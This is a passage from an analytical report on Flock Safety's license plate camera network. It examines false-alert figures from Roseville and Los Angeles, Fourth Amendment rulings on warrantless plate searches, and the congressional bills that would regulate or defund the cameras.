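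None of the five controls would have helped her. The user had a valid login and a genuine reason, and a supervisor reading the log would have seen officers investigating three deaths. Investigators failed afterward by treating a lead as a conclusion and leaving out the witnesses who contradicted it.

### Roseville and the 71%

Hawley's figure for wrong alerts comes from Roseville, near Sacramento, where police reviewed 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles from 2023 and 2024. They classed 1,011, or 71%, as misreads and the other 416 as correct matches. Carscoops (2026), drawing on records that Business Insider obtained, reports that the software that reads the camera images confused similar characters and had trouble with blurry images. One innocent driver kept setting off alerts because the software read a 9 as an 8.

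The police department says that none of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest. Its procedure explains how that is possible:

1. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the plate on the hot list.
2. The dispatcher asks the agency that listed the plate whether it still wants the car.
3. Officers look for the car and read the physical plate themselves.
4. They confirm the number with dispatch before stopping anyone.

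The first step should catch most misreads, because a person looking at the picture can see the 9. The claim of zero bad stops comes from Roseville's own department, which had an obvious interest in the result. But the department also published an embarrassing error rate, which makes the claim easier to believe.

In Roseville, 29% of Flock alerts were correct. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town* compares that figure with Flock's claims of 93% to 99% accuracy, and its headline wrongly says the cameras get plates right only 29% of the time. Nearly all scans produce no alert, so the share of correct alerts does not measure how often the cameras read plates correctly. Roseville says the figure does not apply to historical searches, which would also be useless if the cameras misread 71% of all plates.

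Because wanted cars are so rare, accurate software can still produce mostly wrong alerts, and how many are wrong depends heavily on the assumptions. In the invented figures below, the system catches 95% of wanted cars and handles more than 99.9% of all scans correctly:

| Illustration, per 1,000,000 scans | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 wanted cars, 1 in 5,000 others wrongly matched | 95 | 200 | 68% |
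| 100 wanted cars, 1 in 10,000 others wrongly matched | 95 | 100 | 51% |
| 1,000 wanted cars, 1 in 5,000 others wrongly matched | 950 | 200 | 17% |

Halving the rate of false matches still leaves about half the alerts wrong. The software in the last row is no better than in the first, but there are ten times as many wanted cars. Roseville's 71% is therefore compatible with accurate cameras, but it doesn't prove they were accurate, because a review of alerts alone can't establish the error rate per scan.

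The review also provides little information about wanted cars that the cameras missed, because a misread of a wanted plate usually matches nothing on the hot list and produces no alert. In emails, Roseville supervisors complained about such misses. To measure these misses properly, a department would have to drive cars with known plates past its cameras.

### Los Angeles and the 161 cars

The Los Angeles errors were almost the reverse of Roseville's because they came from the hot list, not the camera. The inspector general reviewed the recorded outcomes of alerts from in-car systems between 1 August and 30 September 2025. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the software had matched the plate correctly, then found that the car was not stolen.

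404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that plates often stayed on the list after police had recovered the car or learned that nobody had stolen it. The driver in such a case may well be the owner. The department blamed other police agencies and owners for delays in clearing the records.

Hawley wrote that Los Angeles "dropped its Flock contract" after the audit showed that officers had stopped 161 wrongly flagged vehicles. The order of events is right, but the sentence could lead readers to wrongly blame Flock's cameras. In Los Angeles, Flock's cameras were on poles, while Axon's were inside police cars and Motorola's were on police car roofs. Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* wrongly attributes the alerts to Flock's software. The confusion may come partly from Los Angeles officers' use of Flock's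 application to search Axon's stored scans.

Flock called the end of the contract a "disappointing pause" and said it hoped to clear up misconceptions. The department's chief information officer, Dean Gialamas, said it wanted a contract covering data, privacy, security and sharing before using Flock again. These complaints about Flock are serious, but they don't concern false alerts.

"Stopped" may also be too strong. The inspector general's summary counts alerts and does not say that all 161 ended in a traffic stop, although news reports describe them that way. The number of stops is uncertain because, according to the summary, the department does not fully or accurately record what officers do after an alert.

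Straight Arrow News calculates an error rate of 32.3% by dividing the 161 cars by the combined total of those cars and the 337 stolen vehicles that police recovered (161 ÷ 498). This is a reasonable estimate of how often officers who followed up a stolen-car alert found that the car wasn't stolen, but it isn't the error rate for all alerts. The alerts involved 5,911 different plates, and police took no action on 4,575 of those plates.

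A mistaken stolen-car alert can be dangerous because Los Angeles officers often treat these alerts as grounds for a "high-risk" stop, in which they call for backup, air support and a supervisor and order the driver out of the car. Department policy requires them to try to verify the alert first, but 404 Media reports that they often don't.

Checking the photograph catches a misread, but it would not have helped here because the plate really was on the list. The relevant safeguard is Roseville's second step, calling the agency that listed the car, which works only if that agency has updated its records. In Minnesota, for example, police tracked an editor at The Drive, a car website, for days and pulled him over because a California department had entered the plate of the car he was reviewing as stolen. Network sharing spreads clerical errors like this one as well as good leads.

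### Data security and the number of cameras

Controls on police officers don't stop an intruder who reaches the data without an account. Roll Call reports that Benn Jordan, who criticized Flock's data storage at the hearing, wants private companies that run surveillance for governments to undergo independent security testing and inspections. He also called for a national privacy law comparable to the European Union's.

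Roll Call's account includes no reply from Flock, but the Los Angeles inspector general says that Flock, Axon and Motorola all meet the FBI's standards for storing criminal justice data. A company can meet those standards and still have weaknesses they don't cover, so Jordan's request for outside testing seems reasonable whether or not he is right about the current state of Flock's systems.

On the day of the hearing, another security researcher, Joshua Michael, published a map showing more than 170,000 Flock cameras and about 300,000 connected devices in total. The company's figure was 120,000 cameras. Hawley cited Michael's work at the hearing.

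Michael says Flock responded by sending him a cease-and-desist letter threatening litigation and telling customers that he was a malicious actor whom it had reported to law enforcement. It has also allegedly filed a trademark complaint against him. Flock did not answer Smalley's request for comment, and none of these reported steps explains why Michael's count is more than 40% higher than its own. The gap could be innocent, since Michael may have counted cameras that Flock has retired or not yet installed, or Flock's 120,000 may leave out some of its video cameras.

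Local governments may not be able to tell from their own records whether existing controls catch misuse and mistaken matches. Around the start of October, officials in St. Lucie County, Florida, found 14 Flock cameras they had not known about and had never issued permits for.

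## Whether searching stored plate records requires a warrant

Most courts that have considered the question let police search stored plate records without a warrant. In October 2026 a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled the other way, and in November a federal judge in Alabama rejected her reasoning. The Supreme Court has decided two major cases about phone location records since 2018 but none about plate readers. Figueroa reports that senators at the September hearing thought Fourth Amendment violations were likely because police can use the network to track people's movements without a warrant.

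The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant, which a judge should issue only if they show probable cause and specify what they want to search. But "search" has a narrower meaning in Fourth Amendment law than in everyday speech. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), the usual test has been whether police intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Lawyers disagree about whether an officer who types a plate number into Flock's database is conducting a search in this legal sense.

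If searching stored plate records requires a warrant and police did not get one, a judge may suppress the evidence, which keeps it out of the trial. There are exceptions for emergencies and for officers who relied in good faith on what the law seemed to allow.

### A plate in plain view

FBI Director Kash Patel argued against requiring a warrant when he testified to the Judiciary Committee in September. He said local agencies collect the data "where there is no reasonable expectation of privacy" and called it "basically publicly available information," according to Roll Call.

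The main precedent on his side is *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Police used a hidden radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements from one place to another, since anyone could have watched him go by. The argument is even easier to make about license plates, which states require drivers to display so that police can read them.

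Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* presents *United States v. Jones* (2012) as a case about trespass, because police had physically attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car. On that reading, *Jones* has no bearing on a camera on a pole. But five justices also thought that long-term tracking of a car invaded the driver's privacy even if no one touched the car, and the Court has since built on their view.

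Patel's phrase "publicly available" fits a passing car better than it fits Flock's database. Anyone can watch a car drive through an intersection, but the public can't search Flock's records to find out where that car was last Tuesday. The FBI's case-by-case access limits how often its agents search the database, but that limit would not excuse a warrantless search if the search required a warrant.

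### The phone cases

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators of a string of store robberies obtained the phone location records of a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, without a warrant. One phone company handed over 127 days of records, and a court ordered another to produce seven days. The records located his phone an average of 101 times a day, each time within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles.

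The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that a phone goes almost everywhere its owner does, including into homes and doctors' offices. Phone companies also keep records on everyone, so police can retrace the movements of someone who was not a suspect at the time. The Court ruled this way even though a private company had collected the data, which weakens Patel's point that the FBI does not collect the data itself.

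The majority called its decision narrow. It did not question conventional tools such as security cameras, it allowed exceptions for emergencies, and it did not decide whether police could obtain less than seven days of records without a warrant. The first limit helps Flock because a plate reader is a camera. However, an ordinary security camera does not let an officer three states away look up every place a car was recently recorded.

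The Supreme Court considered shorter periods of location data in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, less than two months before Hawley opened his investigation. Police looking for a man who had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones nearby. Google logged each phone's location about every two minutes, to within 20 meters. Six justices agreed that obtaining the records was a search, even though police got only two hours of data on Okello Chatrie, whom they then charged.

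Two points in Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion help Flock's critics. She wrote that requesting data for only a short period is no real limit if police can pick the hours they want from an "all-encompassing database." She also wrote that whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds, because an officer can't know that in advance.

Flock's defenders can also quote Kagan. In explaining why *Knotts* did not apply to phone records, she called it crucial that the police in *Knotts* had followed a car on public roads. Plate readers mostly record cars on public roads too. But the tracker in *Jones* mostly followed a car on public roads, and five justices still thought it invaded privacy because it recorded the car's every movement. The use of public roads therefore probably doesn't settle whether police need a warrant. It is harder to say whether the cameras' record is complete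 enough to require one.

Hawley's op-ed depends on the same point. He writes that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy against a "comprehensive" record of where they have been, and that Americans keep some privacy rights when they leave the house. The second statement closely follows a sentence from *Carpenter* that appears in Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026). However, Hawley says only that the Fourth Amendment *should* limit these networks.

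Alasdair Whitney of the Institute for Justice went further at the hearing, calling a warrant requirement "the bare minimum," Roll Call reports. His colleague Robert Frommer says the factors in *Chatrie* fit plate readers "to a T" (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*).

Plate records are an imperfect match for the phone location records in Carpenter. The United States has roughly 285 million registered vehicles, so at 20 billion scans a month the average vehicle is scanned about 70 times, or two to three times a day. Carpenter's phone produced 101 records a day, and Google's system typically produced 720. A plate scan is more precise than Carpenter's records because it photographs the car at a known spot, but it doesn't show where the driver went after parking.

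### How courts have ruled

Before *Chatrie*, judges often decided plate reader cases based on how many sightings the police had obtained. The table lists some of the main rulings in order.

| Case | Cameras or records | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|
| *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (Massachusetts, 2020) | Four cameras on two bridges, with scans kept for a year | No |
| *United States v. Bowers* (Pennsylvania, 2021) | 106 sightings at 33 locations over four and a half months | No |
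| *United States v. Martin* (Virginia, 2024) | Three photographs from a 30-day period | No |
| *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (Virginia, January 2026) | 176 cameras, with scans kept for 21 days | No |
| Melisa Kyle's case (Oklahoma, October 2026) | More than 50 sightings in several states over a month | Yes |
| Judge Bill Lewis's ruling (Alabama, November 2026) | Number of sightings not reported | No |

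*McCarthy* is the leading decision from a state's highest court. Police had used four cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod to follow a drug suspect's trips. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that the cameras revealed too little to count as a search, but said that using enough cameras in enough places would be one. It also thought a one-year retention period was long enough to raise a constitutional problem. Virginia's Supreme Court sided with the police in a 2020 case about Fairfax County's plate readers, but it was interpreting a state data privacy statute, not the Fourth Amendment.

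In *United States v. Martin*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia denied Kumiko Martin's request to suppress evidence from a Flock search. The judge found that three photographs could not show the whole of Martin's movements and limited the ruling to those facts, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn’t Enough* (2024).

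In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a robbery case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, Judge J. Philip Calabrese also refused to suppress plate reader evidence, but he found the question "close and difficult." In the earlier cases he listed, police had typically obtained between two and two dozen sightings, according to *N.D.Ohio*, a legal blog's post on the ruling. He called the record in front of him "a qualitative leap forward" from most of those cases and warned that prosecutors could lose such evidence if police didn't get a warrant.

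Counting sightings to decide whether police conducted a search is hard to reconcile with *Chatrie*. If the answer doesn't depend on what police find, the ruling against Martin can't rest on their having found only three photographs of his car. A judge could still rule the same way by finding the whole network too sparse to track anyone, but that requires evidence about the network, which a defendant in an ordinary criminal case may struggle to get.

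The lawsuit in Norfolk, Virginia, has more of that evidence because it challenges the city's entire camera system. Two residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued in 2024 with lawyers from the Institute for Justice. The city has 176 Flock cameras, or about three per square mile. According to the Institute for Justice, the city's police chief once said that drivers would struggle to get far without passing one. Police throughout Virginia can search the pictures, WHRO (2026) reports.

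Judge Mark Davis refused to dismiss *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* in February 2025 but ruled for the city on 27 January 2026. The federal government had filed a statement supporting the city. Because the cameras take separate pictures in separate places, Davis found that the residents had not shown the system was "capable of tracking the whole of a person's movements," as Courthouse News quotes him. He warned that the answer could change as the technology expands.

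In *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment*, an essay for the privacy group Secure Justice, Parsi objects that Davis treated stored photographs as harmless until somebody analyzes them. Parsi argues that the harm begins with collection, because data can leak or be put to new uses, and people may change their behavior if they know cameras are recording them. That is a good argument for a retention law, but it stretches *Carpenter*, in which the Court ruled on police access to records, not on the phone company's keeping them. A court might see it differently where the police themselves pay for the cameras.

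Parsi's other objection, that Davis gave too much weight to the gaps between cameras, seems stronger. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled against Baltimore's use of surveillance planes in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*. The planes flew only in daylight and their images showed people as little more than dots, but the court held that using the data was a search because police could piece together where people had been.

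The Norfolk appeal was still pending before the Fourth Circuit in early October. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed a brief supporting the residents in April, according to Stop Flock's *Schmidt v. Norfolk*. Davis's decision looks less secure than it did in January, because five months after he ruled, the Supreme Court overturned a Fourth Circuit judgment in *Chatrie*.

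In May 2026 Freddie Alaniz, a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, saw Melisa Kyle's car change lanes without signaling. The car had a California plate, so he looked it up in Flock's national database. He then pulled Kyle over, questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine.

Judge Sara Hill suppressed the drugs on 1 October. She accepted that Flock's records are less detailed than a phone's, but pointed out that phones also move around in public, where people can see their owners. By Smalley's account, she objected that police could passively catalog where people had been "over an extended period of time" and use the information whenever it was convenient. She described the technology as collecting information on every vehicle that passes any camera at any time. That description is closer to the reasoning in *Chatrie* than a count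 of the sightings of Kyle would be.

Flock returned more than 50 sightings of Kyle's car in a month, compared with a national average of about 70. Taxis and delivery vans probably push that average up, so a typical private car may have fewer. Even so, Kyle's car does not seem to have been recorded unusually often. If 50 sightings are too many to search without a warrant, the ruling could cover a large share of American drivers.

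In Alabama, a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex cited Hill's ruling when he asked Judge Bill Lewis to suppress plate reader evidence. Lewis refused in the week of 23 November, according to Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*. He relied on the rule from *Knotts* and wrote that Flock provides only a "snapshot" of a car at one moment. Hill had worried that plate readers could become like a fleet of drones over a city. Lewis replied that a court "may not speculate about what the future may hold for Flock's capabilities."

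He is right that a judge shouldn't suppress evidence because of drones that nobody has launched. But the *Carpenter* majority said courts should take account of more sophisticated systems already in use or in development, and nationwide search is already in use. A month of scans also can't fairly be called a "snapshot," though a single scan can.

Neither ruling binds other judges. A Flock spokesperson told The Washington Post that Hill's decision "goes against the overwhelming weight of authority" and predicted that a higher court would overturn it. Most rulings do favor the company, but many of them came before *Chatrie*. In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, Tokson (2026) argued on 10 November that recent federal and state cases point toward plate readers being unconstitutional. Lewis ruled about two weeks later, so that headline was premature at best. More appeals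 are coming. *Convicted NTX burglar argues Flock camera use violated constitutional rights* (Jones, 2026) covers one from a man connected to five armed robberies in North Texas.

### What the answer turns on

No court has said how many cameras a network must have before police need a warrant to search its stored records. Four cameras on two bridges were too few in a Massachusetts case, and Davis found 176 in one city too few. The number of cameras is a poor measure, because one outside a clinic or a church can reveal more than ten along a highway. A more useful measure would be how often the network records a typical car in a city with many cameras. Flock could calculate that easily, but Hawley does not ask for it in any of the ten questions in his annex. His request for documents on camera placement comes closest.

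How long police keep scans matters less than it did before *Chatrie*, because the justices found that even two hours of phone data required constitutional protection, but it still affects how complete the record is. At the national average, a department that kept scans for seven days would hold about 16 sightings of a car, compared with 70 if it kept them for 30. Flock now recommends seven days, but *Carpenter* involved exactly the same period, so the company can't assume that the change makes its customers legally safe. Flock's answer on how many customers keep data for longer would show how many face a greater legal risk.

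The pooling of plate records may decide these cases. Davis was assessing Norfolk's cameras, while Alaniz could search a national database from his patrol car. If judges consider what the officer *could* have searched, a small town with three cameras and access to National Lookup has a very powerful tracking system. Flock's answer to Hawley's question about nationwide searches would help a defendant prove what the police were able to search.

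Courts are least likely to require a warrant for a single sighting. A hot list alert is much like an officer watching from the corner. A month of sightings, however, can suggest where a driver sleeps, works and worships. A detective can use the same database to look up either, and Kagan rejected a grace period for short requests partly because nobody would know whether it ended after two hours or six days. If judges apply that reasoning to plate readers, they may have to require a warrant for every historical search or for none, and leave finer distinctions to legislatures.

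Hawley's question about wireless signals could also matter. A record linking cars to phones would begin to resemble the cell phone location records in *Carpenter*, and the argument that plates are in plain view would no longer apply to it.

A warrant requirement could also be much stricter for some searches than its supporters suggest. A detective who has a suspect's plate number can tell a judge why he wants that car's history. The investigators in the Brown University shooting had only a description of a car, and they checked it against every car that had driven past. Chatrie's lawyers raised a similar objection to the Google warrant, and the Supreme Court sent the question of whether that warrant was valid back to the Fourth Circuit. In August, Smalley reports, a federal judge in Mississippi held that warrants for all the phones connected to a cell tower were unconstitutional general warrants.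 If courts treated searches by description the same way, police might be unable to get a valid warrant for one. The Brown investigators could probably still have relied on the exception for emergencies, because the gunman was at large.

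## The bills that followed and how far they would go

Hawley announced the Stop Flock Abuse Act on 30 September, a week after the hearing. By 10 November at least nine proposals on plate readers were pending or expected in Congress, according to The Atlanta Focal's *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026). Some would let police keep searching under stricter rules, some would require a warrant first, and some would try to get rid of the cameras, mostly by cutting off federal money.

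An ordinary burglary case shows how each bill would affect police work. A neighbor notices a white van with a ladder rack outside an empty house. The owners return from vacation to find the house burgled, and by the time a detective gets the case, the sighting is 12 days old. The detective wants to search the town's stored scans for white vans with ladder racks that passed that day. At present, whether that search is possible depends on how long the town has chosen to keep its scans. If it keeps them for 30 days, the search takes a few minutes. If it has adopted the seven days that Flock now recommends, the scans are already gone.

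### Hawley's rules

The case for rules is that they can target the abuses people have documented without giving up the searches that solve crimes. They would also bind every vendor, so a city could not escape them by switching from Flock to Axon. Smalley lists the main provisions of Hawley's bill:

- police could keep scans for no more than 10 days
- officers would need written approval before searching
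- supervisors would have to audit searches routinely for warning signs
- companies would have to encrypt the data and could not fit the cameras with facial recognition
- neither companies nor local governments could sell or share data with nongovernmental third parties
- drivers' data would be exempt from public records requests

The 10-day limit is looser than Flock's recommendation, but it would be law, so Flock could not go back to 30 days, and a five-year agreement like the one in Los Angeles would be illegal. If every customer kept scans for the full 10 days, Flock's network would hold about 6.7 billion records at any moment, a third of what it would hold at 30 days.

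The burglary detective would find nothing. That is a real loss, though perhaps not a common one, since Langley has said that over 90% of searches without a full plate happen within a week. The limit would hinder police most in cases they learn about late, such as burglaries of empty houses. The Brown University investigators searched 30 days of records, but they might still have found their suspect under the limit, because they needed only one recent picture with a legible plate.

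The effect of the written approval rule depends on how often an officer must get approval. If every search required a colleague's signature, the Indianapolis officer who averaged about 12 searches a day would have had to justify each one. If officers need approval only once, before they start using the system, the rule adds little to the course and quiz that Los Angeles already requires. Even approval for each search would not stop a search that the department supports, such as the Texas abortion search.

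An audit caught misuse in Chandler, Arizona, but Los Angeles largely neglected the audits its own policy called for. Departments could also neglect audits required by a federal rule unless someone outside the department checks that they happen and there is a consequence for skipping them.

Encryption protects stored data from someone who steals the files, but not from someone who logs in with a stolen password, because the system decrypts the records for any valid account. Multi-factor authentication would address that problem, but Smalley does not list it among the safeguards.

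The facial recognition clause would turn one of Flock's internal policies into law, but it would not restrict the company's searches by clothing. If the clause is worded to cover only what companies may build into a camera, it might not apply to software that examines the pictures later on a server.

*Josh Hawley bill would keep drivers' Flock data from being sold* (Zeff, 2026) highlights the bill's ban on sales. Flock says it does not sell data, so the ban would probably cost Motorola Solutions more than Flock, if it covers the plate reads Motorola sells to lenders and insurers.

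The larger gap is in the sharing ban, which covers only nongovernmental third parties. Hawley's bill would shrink the national database he objected to in August and give its users more paperwork, but police departments could apparently keep using National Lookup to search each other's scans, so an officer in Texas could still look up a car in Illinois.

The bill also does not appear to require a warrant. Smalley's summary does not mention one, and the bill seems to require written approval instead. This is surprising because Hawley compared the searches to the general writs of 1761. But a warrant requirement would also have lost him some police support, and Smalley notes that Hawley has traditionally been friendly to law enforcement.

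### The public records exemption

The case for exempting the plate scans themselves from public records requests is strong. Without an exemption, a stalker could request every sighting of his ex-wife's car and learn her routine, and a suspect could do the same with a witness.

An agency could argue that its audit log of searches is drivers' data too, because it contains the plates that officers looked up. If courts agreed, the exemption would keep outsiders from obtaining these logs, which they have used to catch much of the known misuse, including the Milwaukee and Florida cases.

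Supervisor audits are supposed to fill the gap, but they again make the departments that missed the misuse responsible for finding it. A police chief who would rather not know about misuse would also no longer have to worry that a newspaper might discover it first.

Congress could fix this in a sentence or two by exempting scans while requiring agencies to publish their audit logs with a random code in place of each plate. Anyone reading the log could still see that one officer had searched for the same car 124 times, without learning whose car it was. Congress could also give drivers the right to ask whether anyone had searched for their plate, after a delay long enough to protect an active investigation. The Milwaukee victim would have needed that right, since a coded log would not have revealed whose plate it was.

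### Warrants

Under a warrant requirement, an officer would need a judge's approval to search a car's past movements, and the police department's own approval would no longer be enough. An officer who wanted to track an ex-girlfriend would have to invent a crime and swear to it before a judge, which is much riskier than typing "investigation" as the reason for a search.

In September, the Institute for Justice released a revised model bill that takes this approach. Roll Call reports that it would in most cases require officials to get a warrant for historical location data. It would also limit how long they keep data, how they share it, and how they use current location data. Alasdair Whitney, the institute's witness at the hearing, told senators that none of this would prevent police from finding "a missing child or a stolen car," and that the institute was not asking anyone to turn the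 cameras off.

Whitney chose fairly easy examples. Police usually find a stolen car through a hot list alert, not by searching old scans, and a missing child is an emergency. The burglary is harder because the detective has a witness and a description but no plate, and a judge might reasonably hesitate to approve a search of the scans for every white van in town. If the witness had written down the plate and seen the driver carry a television out of the house, the detective could easily get a warrant, but could also find the registered owner without Flock.

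This is roughly the Durango police chief's objection, and it is somewhat persuasive for minor crimes with thin evidence. A legislature could let police search a few hours of scans around a known crime scene with a lower standard of proof, but require a full warrant to follow one car over days or weeks. That compromise would help the detective, though the Supreme Court's reasoning on phone records leaves it unclear whether the Constitution treats short searches differently.

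Congress can require more than the Constitution does. After the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers had no Fourth Amendment interest in their bank's records, Congress passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act in 1978, which restricted federal access to those records but did not always require a warrant. Congress could likewise settle the rules for plate reader data by statute, without waiting for the courts.

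The warrant bills in Congress are mostly about federal agents. *Congressmen Want to Force Feds to Get Warrant* (Tennant, 2026) reported on 17 July that Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, had introduced one. 100.7 KOOL FM's *Texas Congressman Takes the Flock Camera Fight to Washington* calls it the PRIVACY Act. The bill would require a warrant before federal agencies use data from state or local Flock cameras, except in emergencies, and would restrict federal funds. It would not affect a local detective investigating a burglary, but it might affect an immigration agent who now gets plate data through a cooperative police department.

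Representative Greg Steube, a Florida Republican, went further with the FLAFO Act (H.R. 10606) on 24 September, the day after the hearing. The bill would require federal agencies to get a warrant to buy, operate or access a networked plate reader system. Steube's announcement, *Rep. Steube Introduces FLAFO Act to Rein In Warrantless ‘Flock Safety’ Surveillance*, says state, local and tribal police would also have to adopt substantially similar rules to receive Justice Department grants. The Atlanta Focal lists exceptions for certain defense and security agencies, emergencies such as terrorism, and missing-person cases.

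The bill could apply to the burglary investigation through its grant condition. To keep its grants, a police department would have to make its detective go to a judge. A department that didn't need the money could continue as before.

A third House Republican, Pat Harrigan of North Carolina, proposed his own limits on warrantless surveillance in October, according to *Holy Flock* (Smith, 2026).

### Marlow's case for a ban

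Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union welcomed both Hawley's bill and the broader one from Democrats. He told Smalley that Congress should settle on a single bill to protect people from plate readers, and that "the only way to fully do that is with a ban."

In his testimony, Marlow explains why rules would not be enough for him. He argues that the worst effect of mass surveillance is that people who know about it change what they do. He gives the example of a man struggling with alcoholism who is considering going to Alcoholics Anonymous, which meets every Tuesday night at a local church. If the man knows that a camera will record his car there each week, and that software could work out why, he may stay home. He might worry about the police, or about an insurer finding out and raising his rates.

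If Hawley's bill passed, a driver's insurer could not buy the data and an officer would need approval to look at it, but the camera would still record the driver. He would have to trust that the rules worked, and the cases in Milwaukee and Indianapolis give him reason to doubt it. A warrant requirement would help more, but he would still have to trust police to follow it. Removing the camera is the only remedy that doesn't depend on people following rules.

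Marlow's argument is serious, but it proves less than he wants. His example is hypothetical, and people who stay away from meetings are hard to count. Many other things might already keep a person away, including the chance that a neighbor will recognize the car. A strict enough rule could also remove most of the reason for fear. If police had to delete within minutes every scan that matched no hot list, a weekly visit to a church would leave no history for anyone to search, and the cameras could still find stolen cars. Such a rule would come close to banning stored scans, which are the real concern in Marlow's example.

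A ban would also end the searches that almost everyone wants. Instant deletion would have made the Brown University search impossible, just as removing the cameras would have. Anyone who supports a ban should acknowledge that some similar cases will go unsolved or take longer to solve, though a ban may still be worthwhile.

### Bills that use federal money

Despite their names, none of the bills would directly outlaw a plate reader that a town buys and runs with its own money. The Washington Times (2026) made the same point about the proposals that existed on 20 August, and it appears to be true of the later ones too.

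Part of the reason is constitutional. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress cannot order local officers to carry out a federal program. That rule could also be a problem for Hawley's approval and audit requirements if his bill imposes them directly on police departments. His ban on selling data looks safer, because in *Reno v. Condon* (2000) the Court upheld a similar federal limit on states selling drivers' records. Congress could probably also use its power over interstate commerce to forbid companies to sell the cameras. The sponsors have instead mostly used federal money.

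The broadest bill is the Ban Flock Act, which Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released on 2 October. Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Merkley Unveil Ban Flock Act* (2026) says it would prohibit federal agencies from using plate readers and block federal funding from state and local governments that use them. The bill would also bar federal agencies from accessing plate reader data, according to Rowe's *AOC, Sanders, Merkley roll out bill to ban Flock cameras* (2026), so they could not use scans collected by others. Smalley adds that the bill would let Americans sue the federal government if plate readers violated their rights.

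If "federal funding" means all of it, a town would have to choose between its cameras and federal money for roads, schools and housing, and hardly any would choose the cameras. The courts might not allow such a broad condition. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a threat to withdraw all of a state's existing Medicaid money because it left the states no real choice.

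Representative Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the Protection Against Mass Surveillance Act (H.R. 9800) on 21 July. It would stop federal agencies from buying or operating license plate readers and other automated surveillance systems, including facial recognition. State and local governments could not spend federal funds on such systems but could still spend their own.

Republican Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky introduced the Flock-Off Act (H.R. 10221) on 2 September with fellow Republican Eric Burlison of Missouri. Burlison lists Republicans Lauren Boebert, Paul Gosar, Chip Roy and Victoria Spartz and one Democrat, Ro Khanna of California, as original cosponsors. The bill would bar federal money for covered license plate cameras and for the subscriptions, databases and data-sharing arrangements behind them. It would exempt tolling, as well as cameras that agents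 use against illegal entry and smuggling within a mile of the northern and southern borders. According to Police1's *Bipartisan ‘Flock-Off Act’ would block federal funding for ALPR systems*, agencies would have 180 days to remove or shut down federally funded cameras.

Accounts differ on how much federal funding this bill would cut off. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Could Congress's Anti-Flock Surveillance Bill Ban Automated Traffic Enforcement, Too?*, writes that it would withdraw *all* federal funds from any municipality that contracts with a camera operator. Massie promised something like that in July. The summaries from Burlison and Police1 describe a narrower bill that would only stop federal money from supporting the cameras themselves.

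Fitzgerald also reports that street safety advocates worry the bill could cover speed cameras, because it refers to automatic cameras for "recording of a motor vehicle." In San Francisco, excessive speeding is down 84% where the city has installed speed cameras, and red light cameras have reduced injury crashes by 20%. Massie says he is not targeting drivers who speed or run red lights, and Khanna told Fitzgerald, "I'm for speed and red light cameras." If both men mean it, they should easily be able to exempt cameras that record only violations. But a camera that photographs a speeding car also reads its plate, so the exemption would need to bar cities from keeping those images for other searches.

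A bill from Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, would require states to ban plate readers, except for enforcing tolls and finding stolen vehicles or missing people, to receive some surface transportation funds. Of the bills that rely on funding, it comes closest to separating the uses people like from the ones they fear. It also resembles the condition the Supreme Court upheld in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), which withheld a small share of highway money from states with a drinking age under 21.

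In May, an amendment to a $580 billion transportation bill contained a stricter version of the same offer. The Auto Wire (2026) reports that the amendment would have required places that take federal highway money to stop using plate readers for anything except tolls.

The table applies the proposals to the burglary:

| Proposal | The detective's search on day 12 |
|---|---|
| Stop Flock Abuse Act (Hawley) | Fails, because the scans are gone after 10 days |
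| Institute for Justice model bill | Needs a warrant, if the scans still exist |
| PRIVACY Act (Self) | Goes ahead; a federal agent would need a warrant |
| FLAFO Act, H.R. 10606 (Steube) | Needs a warrant if the department adopts the rules to keep its grants |
| Protection Against Mass Surveillance Act, H.R. 9800 (Burchett) | Goes ahead if no federal money pays for the cameras |
| Flock-Off Act, H.R. 10221 (Massie) | Goes ahead if no federal money pays for the cameras or the service |
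| Krishnamoorthi's bill | Illegal in states that accept the condition, unless the van was stolen |
| Ban Flock Act (Sanders, Merkley, Ocasio-Cortez) | Goes ahead only if the town keeps its cameras and gives up federal funding |

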